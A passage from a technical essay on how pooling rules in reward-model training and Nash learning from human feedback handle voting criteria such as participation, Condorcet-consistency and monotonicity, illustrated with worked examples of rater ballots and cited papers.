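Developers can make the lengths equal by rescaling each comparison before computing the loss. Hollender and Kraiczy show that without this rescaling, unanimity can fail even when the directions are uniform, if the lengths vary by direction. Balancing the directions is harder and may require reweighting the labels or collecting more. A language model can have thousands of features, so a real dataset is unlikely to cover all directions evenly.

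### What a single label guarantees

One guarantee does survive with shared parameters: as noted earlier, a label for y over z with a tiny weight, ε, doesn't shrink y's lead over z. Bareilles and colleagues, who call this local pairwise monotonicity, prove it with a formula that also describes what happens to any other pair. For a Bradley–Terry fit, the lead of a response a over a response b changes by approximately

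ε · σ(r(z) − r(y)) · g(a, b)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(y, z)

where g(a, b) is the gradient of a's lead over b, meaning how that lead responds to each parameter. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. When a and b are y and z themselves, the last product is positive, because H is positive definite. For any other pair, it can have either sign.

A rater's full ballot adds together many such effects. In the length example, the label on prompt 1 raised the length weight, but the three labels on other prompts lowered it by more.

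The theorem requires scores and a loss that vary smoothly, and a minimum where the loss curves upward in every direction. A network with more parameters than labels may have no such minimum unless the developer adds a penalty on the parameters. The theorem is also limited to labels with tiny weight, because one ordinary label could move a complicated model to a different minimum. Bareilles and colleagues prove the result for labels with full weight when rewards are linear and the loss includes a suitable penalty.

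A label can still lower the chosen response's own score. Fageot, Blanchard and colleagues (2025) show this in *Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models*, using a linear reward with two features. Response A is at (1, 0), B is at (2, 0) and C is at (0, 1). A label for A over B lowers the weight on the first feature, because B has more of it. A's score equals that weight, so it falls too, while C's stays the same. Fageot and colleagues warn that raters who notice this may want to withdraw their honest labels or start labelling tactically.

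This also removes a protection described in the previous section. With free scores, a rater who picks a favorite response from a list can never lower that response's reward relative to another's. Suppose earlier labels favored an extra unit of the first feature by 8 to 1 and an extra unit of the second by 800 to 101. A scores 2.08 and C scores 2.07. A rater then picks A as the best of the three, which counts as labels for A over B and A over C. A's score falls to 1.79 and C's to 2.06, so A drops below C even though the rater chose A over C.

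With some kinds of features, a label cannot lower the score of the response it favors. Fageot and colleagues give the example of videos that each have an individual score as well as a score shared across their channel. Their guarantee covers only labels that compare the response with another, so a rater's label for B over C could still lower A's score.

Bareilles and colleagues consider this kind of protection very unlikely for language models, because their sufficient condition would have to hold across every possible response to a prompt. The chosen response's probability is certain to rise if its lead over every other response grows, but they expect this to be rare too.

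The six Llama models in their experiment were the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.2 1B. The researchers trained them with DPO on UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-generated preferences, and recorded the scores of the chosen and rejected responses before and after each training step. The chosen response's score sometimes fell, as mentioned earlier, and the rejected response's score sometimes rose. The base models behaved as expected more often than the instruction-tuned ones, though not reliably.

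Their theory explains how a training step on a pair of responses can lower the chosen response's score. A small enough step widens the gap between the two scores, but it also changes parameters that affect both. If a change that raises the rejected response's score would also raise the chosen one's, then lowering the rejected response's score can lower the chosen one's too. The experiment doesn't measure participation, which would require training once with all of a rater's labels and once without them.

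## Taking a majority vote on each pair before fitting

The fits described so far used every label. If a developer instead takes a majority vote on each pair before fitting, the same loss ranks responses by the Copeland rule rather than the Borda count. With free scores and equal labelling, adding a rater who labels honestly can reverse the ranking of a pair against that rater's preference under Copeland, but never under Borda.

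### Why the vote turns Borda into Copeland

Xiao and colleagues prove this with the same argument that gave the Borda ranking. A fit to pooled labels reproduces each response's total wins over all raters and opponents. After a vote on each pair, only one label per pair remains, so a response's total is the number of opponents it beats. The condition for the best fit becomes

sum over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = number of opponents that y beats by majority

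and a response that beats more opponents gets a higher reward.

The proof requires every pair to have the same total weight. An evenly split pair has no majority and gets no weight in Xiao and colleagues' printed loss, so they assume an odd number of raters or an arbitrary tie-break. A developer can instead enter half a label for each response, which keeps the pair's weight at one and matches the usual Copeland rule, in which a tie counts as one half.

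A Condorcet winner wins all its majority votes, so the fit has a finite optimum only with a penalty on large scores. As with Borda, the penalty leaves the ranking unchanged.

Xiao and colleagues call this method Copeland RLHF and recommend it to developers who collect several labels per pair. Halpern and colleagues claim that many prominent deployments already use majority votes, citing eight works dated 2020 to 2024. Three of these come from OpenAI or Anthropic, and the others are mostly reviews and research papers, so the citations don't show how common the practice is in 2026.

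Reward-model training is akin to computing Copeland winners when the labels are majority votes, but not, in general, when they are pooled. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) makes the comparison for reward-model training as a whole.

### A rater who makes their favorite lose

The Copeland rule is Condorcet-consistent, so by Moulin's theorem it must sometimes fail participation when there are four or more responses and enough raters. An invented example with five responses needs only five raters. The first four rank them as follows:

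- A, C, D, E, B
- B, A, D, E, C
- B, A, E, C, D
- D, C, E, B, A

A fifth rater then joins with the ranking A, B, C, D, E. Every rater labels every pair.

| Response | Copeland, four raters | Copeland, five raters | Borda, four raters | Borda, five raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 10 | 14 |
| B | 2.5 | 4 | 9 | 12 |
| C | 1.5 | 2 | 7 | 9 |
| D | 2 | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| E | 1 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

With four raters, A beats C, D and E by 3–1 and loses to B by 3–1, while B ties with C, D and E. A therefore wins under Copeland. The fifth rater ranks A first, but this changes none of A's wins or losses, because A was already beating C, D and E and still loses to B, now by 3–2. The fifth rater also prefers B to C, D and E, which breaks B's three ties. B now beats every other option and wins, which violates positive involvement as well as participation.

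A fit to the pooled labels puts A first both without the rater's labels, by 10 wins to 9, and with them, by 14 to 12. Under Borda, each label adds one win, so the rater's four labels for A outweigh their three for B. After a majority vote, a label has an effect only if it creates or breaks a tie, and here the only labels that did so were the three for B, against C, D and E, and two for C.

The harm to the rater depends on how strongly training pushes toward high rewards. Suppose the developer adds half the sum of the squared scores to the loss, and the reference policy makes all five responses equally likely. A's score is 0.23 above B's before the fifth rater joins and 0.50 below it afterwards. With β = 1, A's probability falls only from 30% to 26%, and the chance of getting either A or B rises from 54% to 68%. Many people with this rater's ranking would accept that. With β = 5, which pushes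 harder toward high rewards, A falls from 68% to 8% and B rises from 22% to 92%. If C, D and E are equally worthless to the rater, the new policy is worse for them unless they value B at least 87% as much as A.

A majority vote on each pair also prevents the failure in the earlier example, where a rater's full ballot made A lose to the rarely labelled B in the pooled fit. A beats all four opponents in these votes, so it stays on top. But a 1–0 result from one rater then counts as much as a 601–400 result from a thousand.

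Raters who only pick a favorite from a list can't make that favorite lose under Copeland either. Their labels can only help the favorite against other responses, and they don't affect contests between those other responses. In the example with five responses, a fifth rater who had only picked A would have left A in first place.

### Dropping the ties

A developer might keep only pairs with a clear majority. In the example, five of the ten pairs are tied before the fifth rater joins. Dropping them leaves B over A, A over C, D and E, and D over E. B wins its only remaining comparison, so with a light penalty on large scores the fit ranks B above A, which has three wins. B then leads both before and after the fifth rater joins, so this particular failure does not occur.

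Dropping ties gives a different rule from Copeland because the pairs no longer carry equal weight. The new rule is still Condorcet-consistent, so Moulin's theorem still applies. A Condorcet winner wins all its comparisons, so none of them are dropped and it ranks first in the fit.

A second example has no ties at either stage. It keeps the same four raters and adds a fifth, who ranks E, C, D, B, A. A beats C, D and E by 3–2 and loses to B by 4–1. B loses to C, D and E by 3–2, and those three form a cycle in which C beats D, D beats E and E beats C. A has three wins, C, D and E have two each, and B has one.

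Two more raters then join, both with the ranking A, B, C, D, E. B now beats every opponent by 4–3 and wins. If the new raters had stayed away, A, their first choice, would have won. Neither result depends on how the developer treats ties.

### Rules that try to respect majorities

A reward model with shared parameters can't always produce the Copeland ranking. Ge and colleagues therefore study fitting a linear reward to majority-vote labels. They prove that this rule satisfies pairwise majority consistency, which means that if the majority preferences form one complete ranking and some linear reward can produce it, the rule outputs that ranking. But a linear rule that uses only the majority's choices can still reverse a unanimous preference.

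To avoid this, they propose leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality. For first place, this rule picks the response with the highest Copeland score among those that a linear reward can rank first without reversing any unanimous preference. Keeping that choice fixed, it does the same for second place, and so on. The rule outputs the Copeland ranking whenever a linear reward can produce it.

Ge and colleagues prove that their rule satisfies unanimity, pairwise majority consistency and monotonicity for the winner, and that a response ranked first by a majority always wins. The Copeland rule also satisfies monotonicity for the winner, but it does not satisfy participation.

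Condorcet-consistency isn't on their list, and the rule can't have it in general. Suppose four responses have two features each: A is at (0, 0), B at (1, 0), C at (0, 1) and D at (−1, −1). Three raters, each with a linear reward of their own, rank them as follows:

- B, A, C, D, from the weights (3, −1)
- C, A, D, B, from the weights (−2, 3)
- D, A, B, C, from the weights (−1, −2)

A beats each opponent by 2–1, so it is the Condorcet winner. But under any linear reward, A scores zero and the scores of B, C and D add up to zero. At least one of them must then score at least as high as A, so A can never come first alone.

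Leximax Copeland still fails participation when there are enough features. Nasipuri and colleagues show that a linear reward can produce every ranking if the number of responses is at most one more than the number of features, and the features are in general position (no response's features depend on the others' in a special way). Leximax Copeland's score counts outright wins and ignores ties, but with five responses and four such features it still picks the same winners as Copeland in both examples above, A before the new raters join and B afterwards.

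### What pairwise majority consistency implies

Pairwise majority consistency is weaker than Condorcet-consistency. In the example with two features, A beats B, C and D, but B beats C, C beats D and D beats B. The majorities don't form a complete ranking, so pairwise majority consistency allows any winner, while Condorcet-consistency requires A. Moulin's theorem assumes Condorcet-consistency, so it doesn't directly cover a rule that satisfies only the weaker property.

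The proof covers such a rule if the rule can output every ranking. The earlier ten-voter argument adds voters until a Condorcet winner appears. In one case it reaches 15 voters whose majorities form the ranking C, A, B, D, and in the other it reaches 17 voters whose majorities form the ranking A, B, C, D. Pairwise majority consistency therefore determines the winner in both cases, which is all the proof requires.

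With fewer features, a linear reward may be unable to produce those rankings. Pairwise majority consistency then requires nothing of the rule, so the proof no longer works. Whether a linear reward can fail participation depends on its features and on what the rule does when it can't follow the majorities. The previous section showed that linear rewards can also fail for reasons unrelated to majority votes.

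### Adding slack to a linear reward

Nasipuri and colleagues (October 2026) get around the limits of linear rewards by giving each rated response an adjustment of its own, called slack:

r(y) = w₁ · φ₁(y) + … + w_d · φ_d(y) + slack(y)

With enough slack, any ranking is possible. Linear programming, a standard method for optimising a linear quantity under linear constraints, finds the weights that need the least total slack while every required pair is in the right order by at least a fixed margin. Each weight must lie between −1 and 1, because otherwise the program could often meet the margin just by making the weights larger.

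They give three programs, which differ in the pairs they require and in what they minimise:

- The first requires every unanimous preference. It also requires every majority preference, but only if the majorities contain no cycle anywhere.
- The second discards some majority preferences to break the cycles and requires the rest. It never discards a unanimous preference.
- The third has the same requirements as the second but also charges the linear part for each pair that it fails to order correctly by the full margin without slack.

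The first program satisfies pairwise majority consistency but not Condorcet-consistency. One cycle among low-ranked responses makes it drop every majority preference that isn't unanimous, including those that put a Condorcet winner first. The second and third programs keep the majority preferences for a Condorcet winner, because it loses to no other response and so can't be part of a cycle. With the slack included, both programs are Condorcet-consistent, and Moulin's theorem applies to them.

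The example without ties shows the second program failing. With five raters, the majority preference for B over A is part of three cycles, one through each of C, D and E. If the program discards as few majority preferences as possible, it has to discard this one. The remaining preferences put A above C, D and E, and those three above B, so A comes first. After the two raters who prefer A join, the majorities form the ranking B, A, C, D, E, so the program has no cycle to break and B comes first.

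In the same example, the first program starts with no requirements, because the majorities contain cycles and the five raters don't all agree on any pair. It can therefore give every response the same score. If the tie-break picks A, the two new raters again change the winner from A to B.

| Rule | Pairwise majority consistency | Condorcet-consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Free scores fitted to majority-vote labels | Yes | Yes |
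| Linear reward fitted to majority-vote labels | If a linear reward can produce the ranking | Not in general |
| Leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality | If a linear reward can produce the ranking | Not in general |
| First program, with slack | Yes | No |
| Second and third programs, with slack | Yes | Yes |
| Second and third programs, linear part alone | Not in general | Not in general |

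The last row matters most in practice because responses that the policy writes later have no slack of their own, so the developer can score them only with the linear part. That part may violate the majority axioms, in which case Moulin's theorem doesn't cover it, but it can still fail participation. When a linear reward can satisfy the required preferences by the chosen margin, the program needs no slack, and the linear part has the same failures as the full reward.

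Nasipuri and colleagues tested the linear parts on a dataset in which groups of five people each ranked four AI-written statements. In samples of 500 questions, an ordinary linear Bradley–Terry fit reversed 17.51% of the required unanimous and majority preferences. The third program reversed 1.39%, which gives the difference of 16.12 percentage points mentioned earlier. They measured these rates on the comparisons used for fitting, so the result doesn't show how well the rewards follow majorities on new responses. They didn't test what happens when a rater joins.

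### Changing the loss instead

*Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) keeps the individual labels and replaces the logistic loss with losses that level off, so once a pair is clearly in the right order, widening its gap barely lowers the loss. The paper presents one such loss as a smooth version of Copeland's rule and another as a smooth version of Kemeny's.

The consistency proof for the Copeland version considers one pair at a time and shows that the best gap has the sign that the majority prefers, which is also true of the ordinary logistic loss. With several pairs and free scores, the result is closer to Kemeny's rule than to Copeland's. As the loss approaches a sharp step and the penalty on large gaps becomes negligible, minimising the loss means minimising the total of the majority margins that the ranking contradicts, which is Kemeny's criterion.

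The difference hardly matters for participation, since Kemeny's rule is also Condorcet-consistent and can violate participation with as few as four voters. Brandt and colleagues cite a result by Joaquín Pérez that all common Condorcet-consistent rules except maximin and Young's rule violate even a weaker form of participation. (Young's rule elects the alternative that needs the fewest voters removed to become a Condorcet winner.) Maximin depends on the size of each majority, so a developer who keeps only the majority-vote labels cannot use it.

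### Majority agreement or participation

The best argument for majority-vote labels is that Borda can overrule a majority in a way raters would find hard to accept. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example in which five people rank three colors just as the five raters in the first section ranked A, B and C. Most of the five people put blue first, but red wins the Borda count.

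A majority's defeat is easier to notice than a no-show paradox, because it is visible in the ballots, while finding the paradox requires a recount without one of the raters. Under Copeland, joining also can't hurt an honest rater if there is a Condorcet winner both before and after they join. If most prompts have a clear majority favorite, a developer could reasonably accept rare failures of participation in exchange for always choosing that favorite. Brandt and colleagues add that Condorcet-consistent rules are less open to strategic voting than rules such as Borda and handle changes in the list of alternatives better.

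But the majority's favorite may not be the better response. In the color example, two people rank blue last and nobody ranks red last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favoring broadly acceptable responses over those that a narrow majority prefers. They also report the usual criticism that it can reward bland responses over distinctive ones. Broad acceptability may be what the developer wants in a reply that millions of people will read, but overruling a majority's first choice is harder to defend in a vote that gives raters real authority.

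Xiao and colleagues argue that a desirable rule should satisfy at least one of their three majority axioms, and they don't discuss participation. Yet they also propose that if three raters prefer one response and two prefer another, the model should produce the first 60% of the time and the second 40%, to avoid ignoring the minority. As shown earlier, fitting to the pooled labels can give those proportions. Fitting to the majority-vote label instead pushes the winner's probability toward 100% unless there is a penalty.

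When a prompt has only two responses and their scores are free, the pooled fit already ranks the majority's choice first and satisfies participation. Taking a vote before fitting doesn't improve the ranking, and it discards the size of the majority. The choice between Condorcet-consistency and participation arises with four or more responses, where Moulin's theorem applies.

Linear rewards involve a similar choice between participation and pairwise majority consistency. With the perfectly balanced comparisons described earlier, the logistic loss always satisfies participation, but Nasipuri and colleagues note that it can still violate pairwise majority consistency. Dong and colleagues credit Hollender and Kraiczy with a reweighting of the Bradley–Terry loss that enforces pairwise majority consistency. When linear rewards can produce every ranking, such a method must sometimes violate participation.

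When each pair has only one rater, that rater's label is the majority vote. Xiao and colleagues point out that ordinary RLHF and Copeland RLHF are then identical, and they offer this as a reason why RLHF works well in practice. They also call the equivalence largely incidental, since it results from the cost of extra labels.

Each majority in this argument is one person's label. Suppose 60% of a population prefers A to each of four other responses, and the developer asks a different randomly chosen person about each of A's four pairs. The chance that A wins all four is 0.6⁴, or about 13%. The fit will put a response first if it wins all its labels, but a majority of the population may not prefer that response to each of the others.

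Participation also means something different here, because an extra rater can't add a vote to a pair that already has its one label. The developer instead gives them an unlabelled pair or a new prompt. Their honest labels can still hurt a response they prefer, either through comparisons with a shared opponent or through shared parameters.

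## Nash learning and randomised outcomes

Moulin's theorem covers rules that pick a single winner. A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a pooling rule can instead assign a probability to each response. One such rule is Condorcet-consistent and still satisfies a version of participation. A training method called Nash learning from human feedback approximates this rule.

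### The margin game

Nash learning replaces the reward model with a preference model. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, train a model that reads two responses and estimates the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. They then look for a policy that no other policy beats:

maximise over π the minimum over π′ of P(π beats π′)

For one prompt with a fixed list of responses, this is a game that one can solve exactly. Two players each name a response, y and z, and the first player's payoff is the majority margin M(y, z), the number of raters who prefer y to z minus the number who prefer z to y. If the players choose at random with probabilities p and q, the expected payoff is

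M(p, q) = sum over y and z of p(y) · q(z) · M(y, z)

Swapping the players reverses the sign of M(p, q), so neither has an advantage. By the minimax theorem, at least one p has M(p, q) ≥ 0 for every q, which makes it a maximal lottery.

If n raters label every pair, the chance that p beats q is 1/2 + M(p, q)/(2n), so the two games have the same solutions. Halpern and colleagues therefore equate Nash learning on a fixed prompt, without a drift penalty, with the maximal lottery.

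The lottery gives a Condorcet winner probability 1. In a cycle of three responses, it gives each a probability proportional to the margin between the other two. Suppose four raters rank A, B, C, five rank B, C, A, and six rank C, A, B. A beats B by 5, B beats C by 3, and C beats A by 7, so the lottery gives A 3/15, B 7/15 and C 5/15. An opponent who always plays A beats B by 5 with probability 7/15 and loses to C by 7 with probability 5/15, so the opponent's expected margin is zero.

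With an odd number of raters who all give strict rankings, there is exactly one maximal lottery. With an even number there can be several, but *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) shows that such cases are negligible among all possible electorates.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* tested the idea on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, using 2,048 synthetic comparisons of three colors. When the population's preferences formed an even cycle, a policy trained by self-play output each color about a third of the time, while ordinary RLHF settled on one arbitrary color.

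### When one lottery is better than another

A rater's ranking of single responses does not settle how they rank lotteries over those responses. One way to compare two lotteries is to draw a response from each and favour the lottery more likely to produce the response the rater prefers. Brandt, Lederer and Suksompong (2022), in *Incentives in Social Decision Schemes with Pairwise Comparison Preferences*, call this the pairwise comparison extension. It can compare any two lotteries, but the results can be inconsistent. Suppose a rater ranks four responses A, B, C, D from best to worst. A coin flip between A and D ties with both a coin flip between B and C and B for certain, yet B for certain beats the coin flip between B and C.

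Stochastic dominance, the stricter test used earlier for policies, favors one lottery over another if, for every k, it gives the rater at least as high a chance of getting one of their k favorite responses. The favored lottery then has at least as high an expected value for the rater, whatever numbers they attach to the responses. For many pairs of lotteries, this test favors neither, but when it does favor one, the pairwise test does too.

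### Why joining can't hurt

*Welfare Maximization Entices Participation* (Brandl, Brandt and Hofbauer, 2015) proves that maximal lotteries satisfy participation under the pairwise test. Let M be the margins before a new rater joins, and let p be their maximal lottery. Let R(y, z) be 1 if the new rater prefers y to z, and −1 if they prefer z. The new margins are M + R, and their maximal lottery is p′.

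- Nothing beats p′ in the new game, so M(p′, p) + R(p′, p) ≥ 0.
- Nothing beats p in the old game, so M(p, p′) ≥ 0, which is the same as M(p′, p) ≤ 0.

Together these give R(p′, p) ≥ 0, so the rater is at least as likely to prefer a draw from the new lottery over a draw from the old one as the reverse. For a group, R is the sum of the members' values, which can't be negative, so at least one member is no worse off.

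The ranked pairs example, where two raters made their favorite lose, shows the difference. The 22 original raters produce a lottery with 27% for B, 36% each for C and D, and none for A. When two raters with the ranking A, B, C, D join, the lottery becomes 30% for A, 50% for B and 20% for D, so the two raters gain by either test.

The guarantee doesn't promise a gain, though. If the same responses have positive probability before and after, both quantities in the proof are zero and the rater exactly breaks even. Take the 15 raters in the cycle above and add two who rank A, B, C:

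| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 raters | 20.0% | 46.7% | 33.3% |
| 17 raters | 29.4% | 29.4% | 41.2% |

When the newcomers join, their first choice (A) and last choice (C) both become more likely, and their second choice (B) becomes less likely. By the pairwise test, they are neither better nor worse off. By expected value, they are worse off if they value B above about 0.55 on a scale where C is 0 and A is 1, so a rater who mostly wants to avoid C has good reason to regret joining.

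Aziz (2016), in *Participation Incentives in Randomized Social Choice*, distinguishes three versions of the criterion. The weakest requires that abstaining never gives the rater a lottery they strictly prefer. The second requires that participating always gives a lottery at least as good as abstaining does. The strongest requires that participating gives a strictly better lottery whenever a better one exists. When lotteries are compared by stochastic dominance, maximal lotteries meet only the weakest version, while choosing at random among tied Borda winners meets the second.

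Brandt, Geist and Peters prove that, with four or more alternatives and at least 12 voters, no Condorcet-consistent lottery rule can guarantee that voting gives every voter a result at least as good, by stochastic dominance, as abstaining.

### The converse, and Moulin

Brandl et al. also prove a converse. A rule must return maximal lotteries if it is Condorcet-consistent, gives the same result whenever every rater is duplicated the same number of times, and never makes a joining group worse off in total by the pairwise test.

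Suppose instead that such a rule returns a lottery p that isn't maximal. Some response x then beats p on average. Copying the electorate k times doesn't change p. Now suppose a group joins, made up of k copies of the electorate with every ranking reversed, plus one rater who ranks x first. The reversed copies cancel the originals, so the last rater decides every majority and x wins with certainty. But the reversed raters in total prefer p to x by an amount that grows with k. When k is large, the one supporter of x can't outweigh this, so the group as a whole would have done better by not joining.

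The converse needs this demanding version of the criterion. One rule picks the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise makes every response equally likely. Brandl and colleagues note that this rule satisfies the weakest form of the criterion under stochastic dominance. However, it sometimes picks a response that every rater thinks is worse than another.

None of this contradicts Moulin's theorem, which applies only to rules that pick one certain winner for every set of ballots. When no Condorcet winner exists, a maximal lottery can shift some probability between responses where a single-winner rule would have to switch from one to another. Randomising avoids the impossibility only if the pairwise test is accepted as the measure of whether a rater is worse off, because the result of Brandt, Geist and Peters covers lotteries too.

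### Rounding the lottery or the margins

If a model always gives its most likely response, the lottery becomes a single winner. The resulting rule is still Condorcet-consistent, so Moulin's theorem applies when there are four or more responses. This rule fails the participation criterion even with three. In the table above, B is the most likely response with 15 raters and C is the most likely with 17, so the two added raters change the winner from their second choice to their last.

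Majority-vote labels cause a problem at an earlier stage because they replace every margin with +1, 0 or −1, as some authors do when they define maximal lotteries. The proof then fails, because a rater's labels leave the payoff unchanged on most pairs and reverse it on a few.

In an invented example with five raters, two rank D > C > A > B, two rank A > B > D > C, and one ranks B > C > A > D. Two more raters then join, both with the ranking B > C > D > A.

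| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full margins, five raters | 60.0% | 0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| Full margins, seven raters | 42.9% | 42.9% | 14.3% | 0% |
| Majority-vote labels, five raters | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0% |
| Majority-vote labels, seven raters | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0% | 33.3% |

With the full margins, the two newcomers gain by stochastic dominance. With majority-vote labels, they reverse only A's majority over D. D then replaces C in the lottery, although both newcomers prefer C to D. They are worse off under any utilities consistent with their rankings, so even the weakest form of participation fails.

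A different formula can't fix this without creating another problem. Brandl and colleagues cite a theorem that no rule based only on which responses beat which can satisfy that weakest form and also give zero probability to every response that all raters rank below some other response.

### The drift penalty

In practice, Nash learning penalises drift from a reference policy, as RLHF does. Write K(p) for the Kullback–Leibler divergence of p from the reference policy. When p plays against q, the payoff becomes

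P(p beats q) − τ · K(p) + τ · K(q)

where a larger τ means a stronger penalty. Munos and colleagues prove that this game has exactly one equilibrium. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies it as a quantal response equilibrium, a standard model in game theory of players who choose better options more often but not always.

Does participation survive? Let g(p′, p) be the chance that the new rater prefers a draw from p′ to a draw from p, minus one half, and let S(p′, p) be the sum of the same quantity over the n earlier raters. Since P is an average over raters, the two equilibrium conditions are

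[S(p′, p) + g(p′, p)] / (n + 1) ≥ τ · [K(p′) − K(p)]

S(p, p′) / n ≥ τ · [K(p) − K(p′)]

Multiply the first by n + 1 and the second by n, then add them. The S terms cancel, which leaves

g(p′, p) ≥ τ · [K(p′) − K(p)]

A rater therefore cannot lose by joining if their arrival moves the policy further from the reference or leaves it equally far away. If their arrival moves the policy closer, the bound is negative and the rater may lose, but by at most τ · K(p).

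Such losses do occur. At the equilibrium, the inequality sharpens into an equation:

g(p′, p) = τ · [K(p′) − K(p) + (n + 1) · KL(p ‖ p′) + n · KL(p′ ‖ p)]

The last two terms are never negative, but they can be too small to offset a fall in drift. Suppose 15 raters split evenly among the three rankings of the cycle, and the reference policy writes A and C equally often but B 10,000 times less often than either. For a very small τ, the policy gives each response a probability close to one third. Adding a sixteenth rater with the ranking A, B, C moves the probabilities close to 37.5%, 25% and 37.5%. Drift falls by about 0.75 because B is now less likely, while the other two terms add only about 0.52, so the rater is worse off by roughly 0.23τ. At τ = 0.001, the harm is tiny, as the chance that they prefer the new policy's response to the old one's is just under 50%.

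The harm comes from averaging, because the total penalty is nτ for n raters and rises to (n + 1)τ when another joins. The new rater therefore adds their own preferences and a little extra pull toward the reference policy, which they may not want.

If the developer adds up the raters' payoffs and keeps the total penalty fixed at τ, the conditions become

S(p′, p) + g(p′, p) ≥ τ · [K(p′) − K(p)]

S(p, p′) ≥ τ · [K(p) − K(p′)]

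Adding them gives g(p′, p) ≥ 0, so participation holds again under the pairwise test. But keeping the total penalty fixed is equivalent to averaging over raters with a penalty of τ/n, which shrinks as raters join. Developers can't use this remedy if they want the penalty to keep the model near a trusted policy however many people label.

### Learned preferences and uneven labels

The proof assumes that a new rater adds the same weight to every pair. A preference model estimates the share of raters who prefer each response, so when some pairs have more labels than others, a new rater's label has less weight on the pairs with more labels.

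Suppose A leads B by 2–1, B leads C by 200–100, and C leads A by 200–100. Nash learning on these shares gives each response a probability of one third, because all three leads are two to one. A rater with the ranking A, B, C then joins and labels all three pairs honestly. A's lead over B becomes 3–1, while the other two shares barely change. C's probability increases with A's lead over B, so it rises to 42.9%, while A falls to 28.8% and B to 28.2%. The rater's honest labels have therefore made both responses they prefer to C less likely.

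Munos and colleagues list as an advantage of preference models that, with unlimited data, they don't depend on how often each pair came up in training. With limited data, the same property gives one label on a rare pair much more influence than one on a common pair.

Using raw margins instead of shares makes the proof work again, however uneven the earlier labels are. A pair that the rater skips adds zero to the margins. Fitting one Bradley–Terry reward to the same labels does not give a rater who labels everything the same protection. But raw margins make the result depend on how many labels the developer bought for each pair. In this example, they give C a probability below 1% before the new rater joins, only because few people compared A with B.

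The proof also fails for a neural network, because with shared parameters, a new rater's labels no longer change the estimated margins by exactly that rater's preferences. Training the policy against versions of itself only approximates the equilibrium. *Jackpot!* lists participation among the advantages of maximal lotteries, but the theorem doesn't cover a policy trained this way.

### What maximal lotteries give up

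Maximal lotteries aren't monotonic, so a rater who moves an option up can lower its probability. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by a margin of 5, and one of the raters ranks C, B, A. If that rater moves A above B, A's lead over B grows to 7, but A's probability falls from 33.3% to 29.4%, and C's rises to 41.2%.

Maximal lotteries aren't strategyproof either. Brandt, Lederer and Suksompong give an example in which two voters rank A, B, C, two rank B, C, A, and one ranks C, A, B. The lottery gives A 60% and the others 20% each. If one of the voters who rank B, C, A claims to rank C, A, B, then C gets 60% and A only 20%, which moves probability from that voter's last choice to their second. The paper also proves that with at least four alternatives and an odd number of voters (five or more), every Condorcet-consistent lottery can be manipulated, as judged by the pairwise test.

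Adding a new response can also improve an existing response's chance of selection. In an example from *Distortion in Online Voting* (2026), a response that loses 2–1 to its only rival is never selected. Adding a third response creates a cycle and raises the loser's chance to one third. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) finds that small shifts in the population can change the lottery even when every majority stays the same.

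Random dictatorship avoids most of these problems. It picks a rater at random and returns that rater's favorite response, so each response's probability equals its share of first places. It is strategyproof, and joining strictly helps every rater unless their favorite already has a probability of 1. But a response that 60% of raters rank first gets only 60% of the probability. The method also requires each rater's favorite, which pairwise tallies don't record.

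Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, try to approximate from pairwise data the share of raters who have each response as their favorite. For each response, they find the opponent it does worst against and measure the share of preferences the response gets in that comparison. The share of raters who have the response as their favorite can't be higher than this. The policy gives each response a probability proportional to this upper limit.

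Kim and colleagues' rule is monotonic, and it bounds how much a group can gain by misreporting. In a test with 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, manipulation raised the probability of a group's favorite by an average of 0.012 under Nash learning and 0.0009 under a version of their rule that leans somewhat toward majority favorites. They also prove that no rule can be both proportional in their sense and Condorcet-consistent.

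They don't test participation, and an invented example shows that their rule fails it. Seven raters rank A, D, C, B and three rank D, C, B, A. The rule gives A 70% and D 30%, because no rater ranks B or C above D. When an eleventh rater joins with the ranking A, B, C, D, the probabilities become 61.5% for A, 7.7% each for B and C, and 23.1% for D. By joining, the rater has made their first choice less likely. They are also worse off by the pairwise test, since a response drawn after they join has a 26.9% chance of being worse for them than one drawn before, and a 23.1% chance of being better. A maximal lottery would have chosen A for certain with or without the eleventh rater.

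## Ratings, quorums, rater screening and group protection

Developers do more with raters' answers than fit a reward to them. They average ratings, set a minimum number of answers, drop raters who look unreliable, and sometimes protect groups separately. Any of these steps can make an honest rater's preferred response lose. It can happen even with only two responses, where both a plain majority vote and a Bradley–Terry fit to every label satisfy participation. (The examples below use invented numbers unless they name a source.)

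### Average ratings

Some projects ask raters to score each response instead of comparing two. If everyone scores both responses, the two averages have the same divisor, so averaging is safe for the same reason that points rules are. The argument fails when one response has more ratings than the other.

Suppose A averages 4.5 out of 5 over two ratings and B averages 4.4 over 100. A strict rater then gives A 3 and B 1. A's average falls to 4.0 and B's only to 4.37, so B wins. A new rating moves an average of n ratings by

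(new rating − old average) / (n + 1)

which is −1.5/3 for A and −3.4/101 for B. The rater was much harsher on B, but one rating among 101 hardly matters.

*Grading and Ranking Large number of candidates* (2023) defines participation differently for voters who grade only some candidates. If a voter thinks a candidate's grade is too high, abstaining on that candidate must not bring the grade closer to the one the voter wanted. Averaging meets this standard in the strict rater's case, because both averages moved towards the rater's own ratings. But a policy trained on these averages depends on which response scores higher, and that changed to the response the rater liked less.

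The simplest remedy is to have the same people rate both responses. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes an NVIDIA dataset collected this way. It has 10,681 prompts with two responses each. Raters score both responses, one after the other, from 0 to 4 on helpfulness and four other qualities. The reward model learns to predict the scores.

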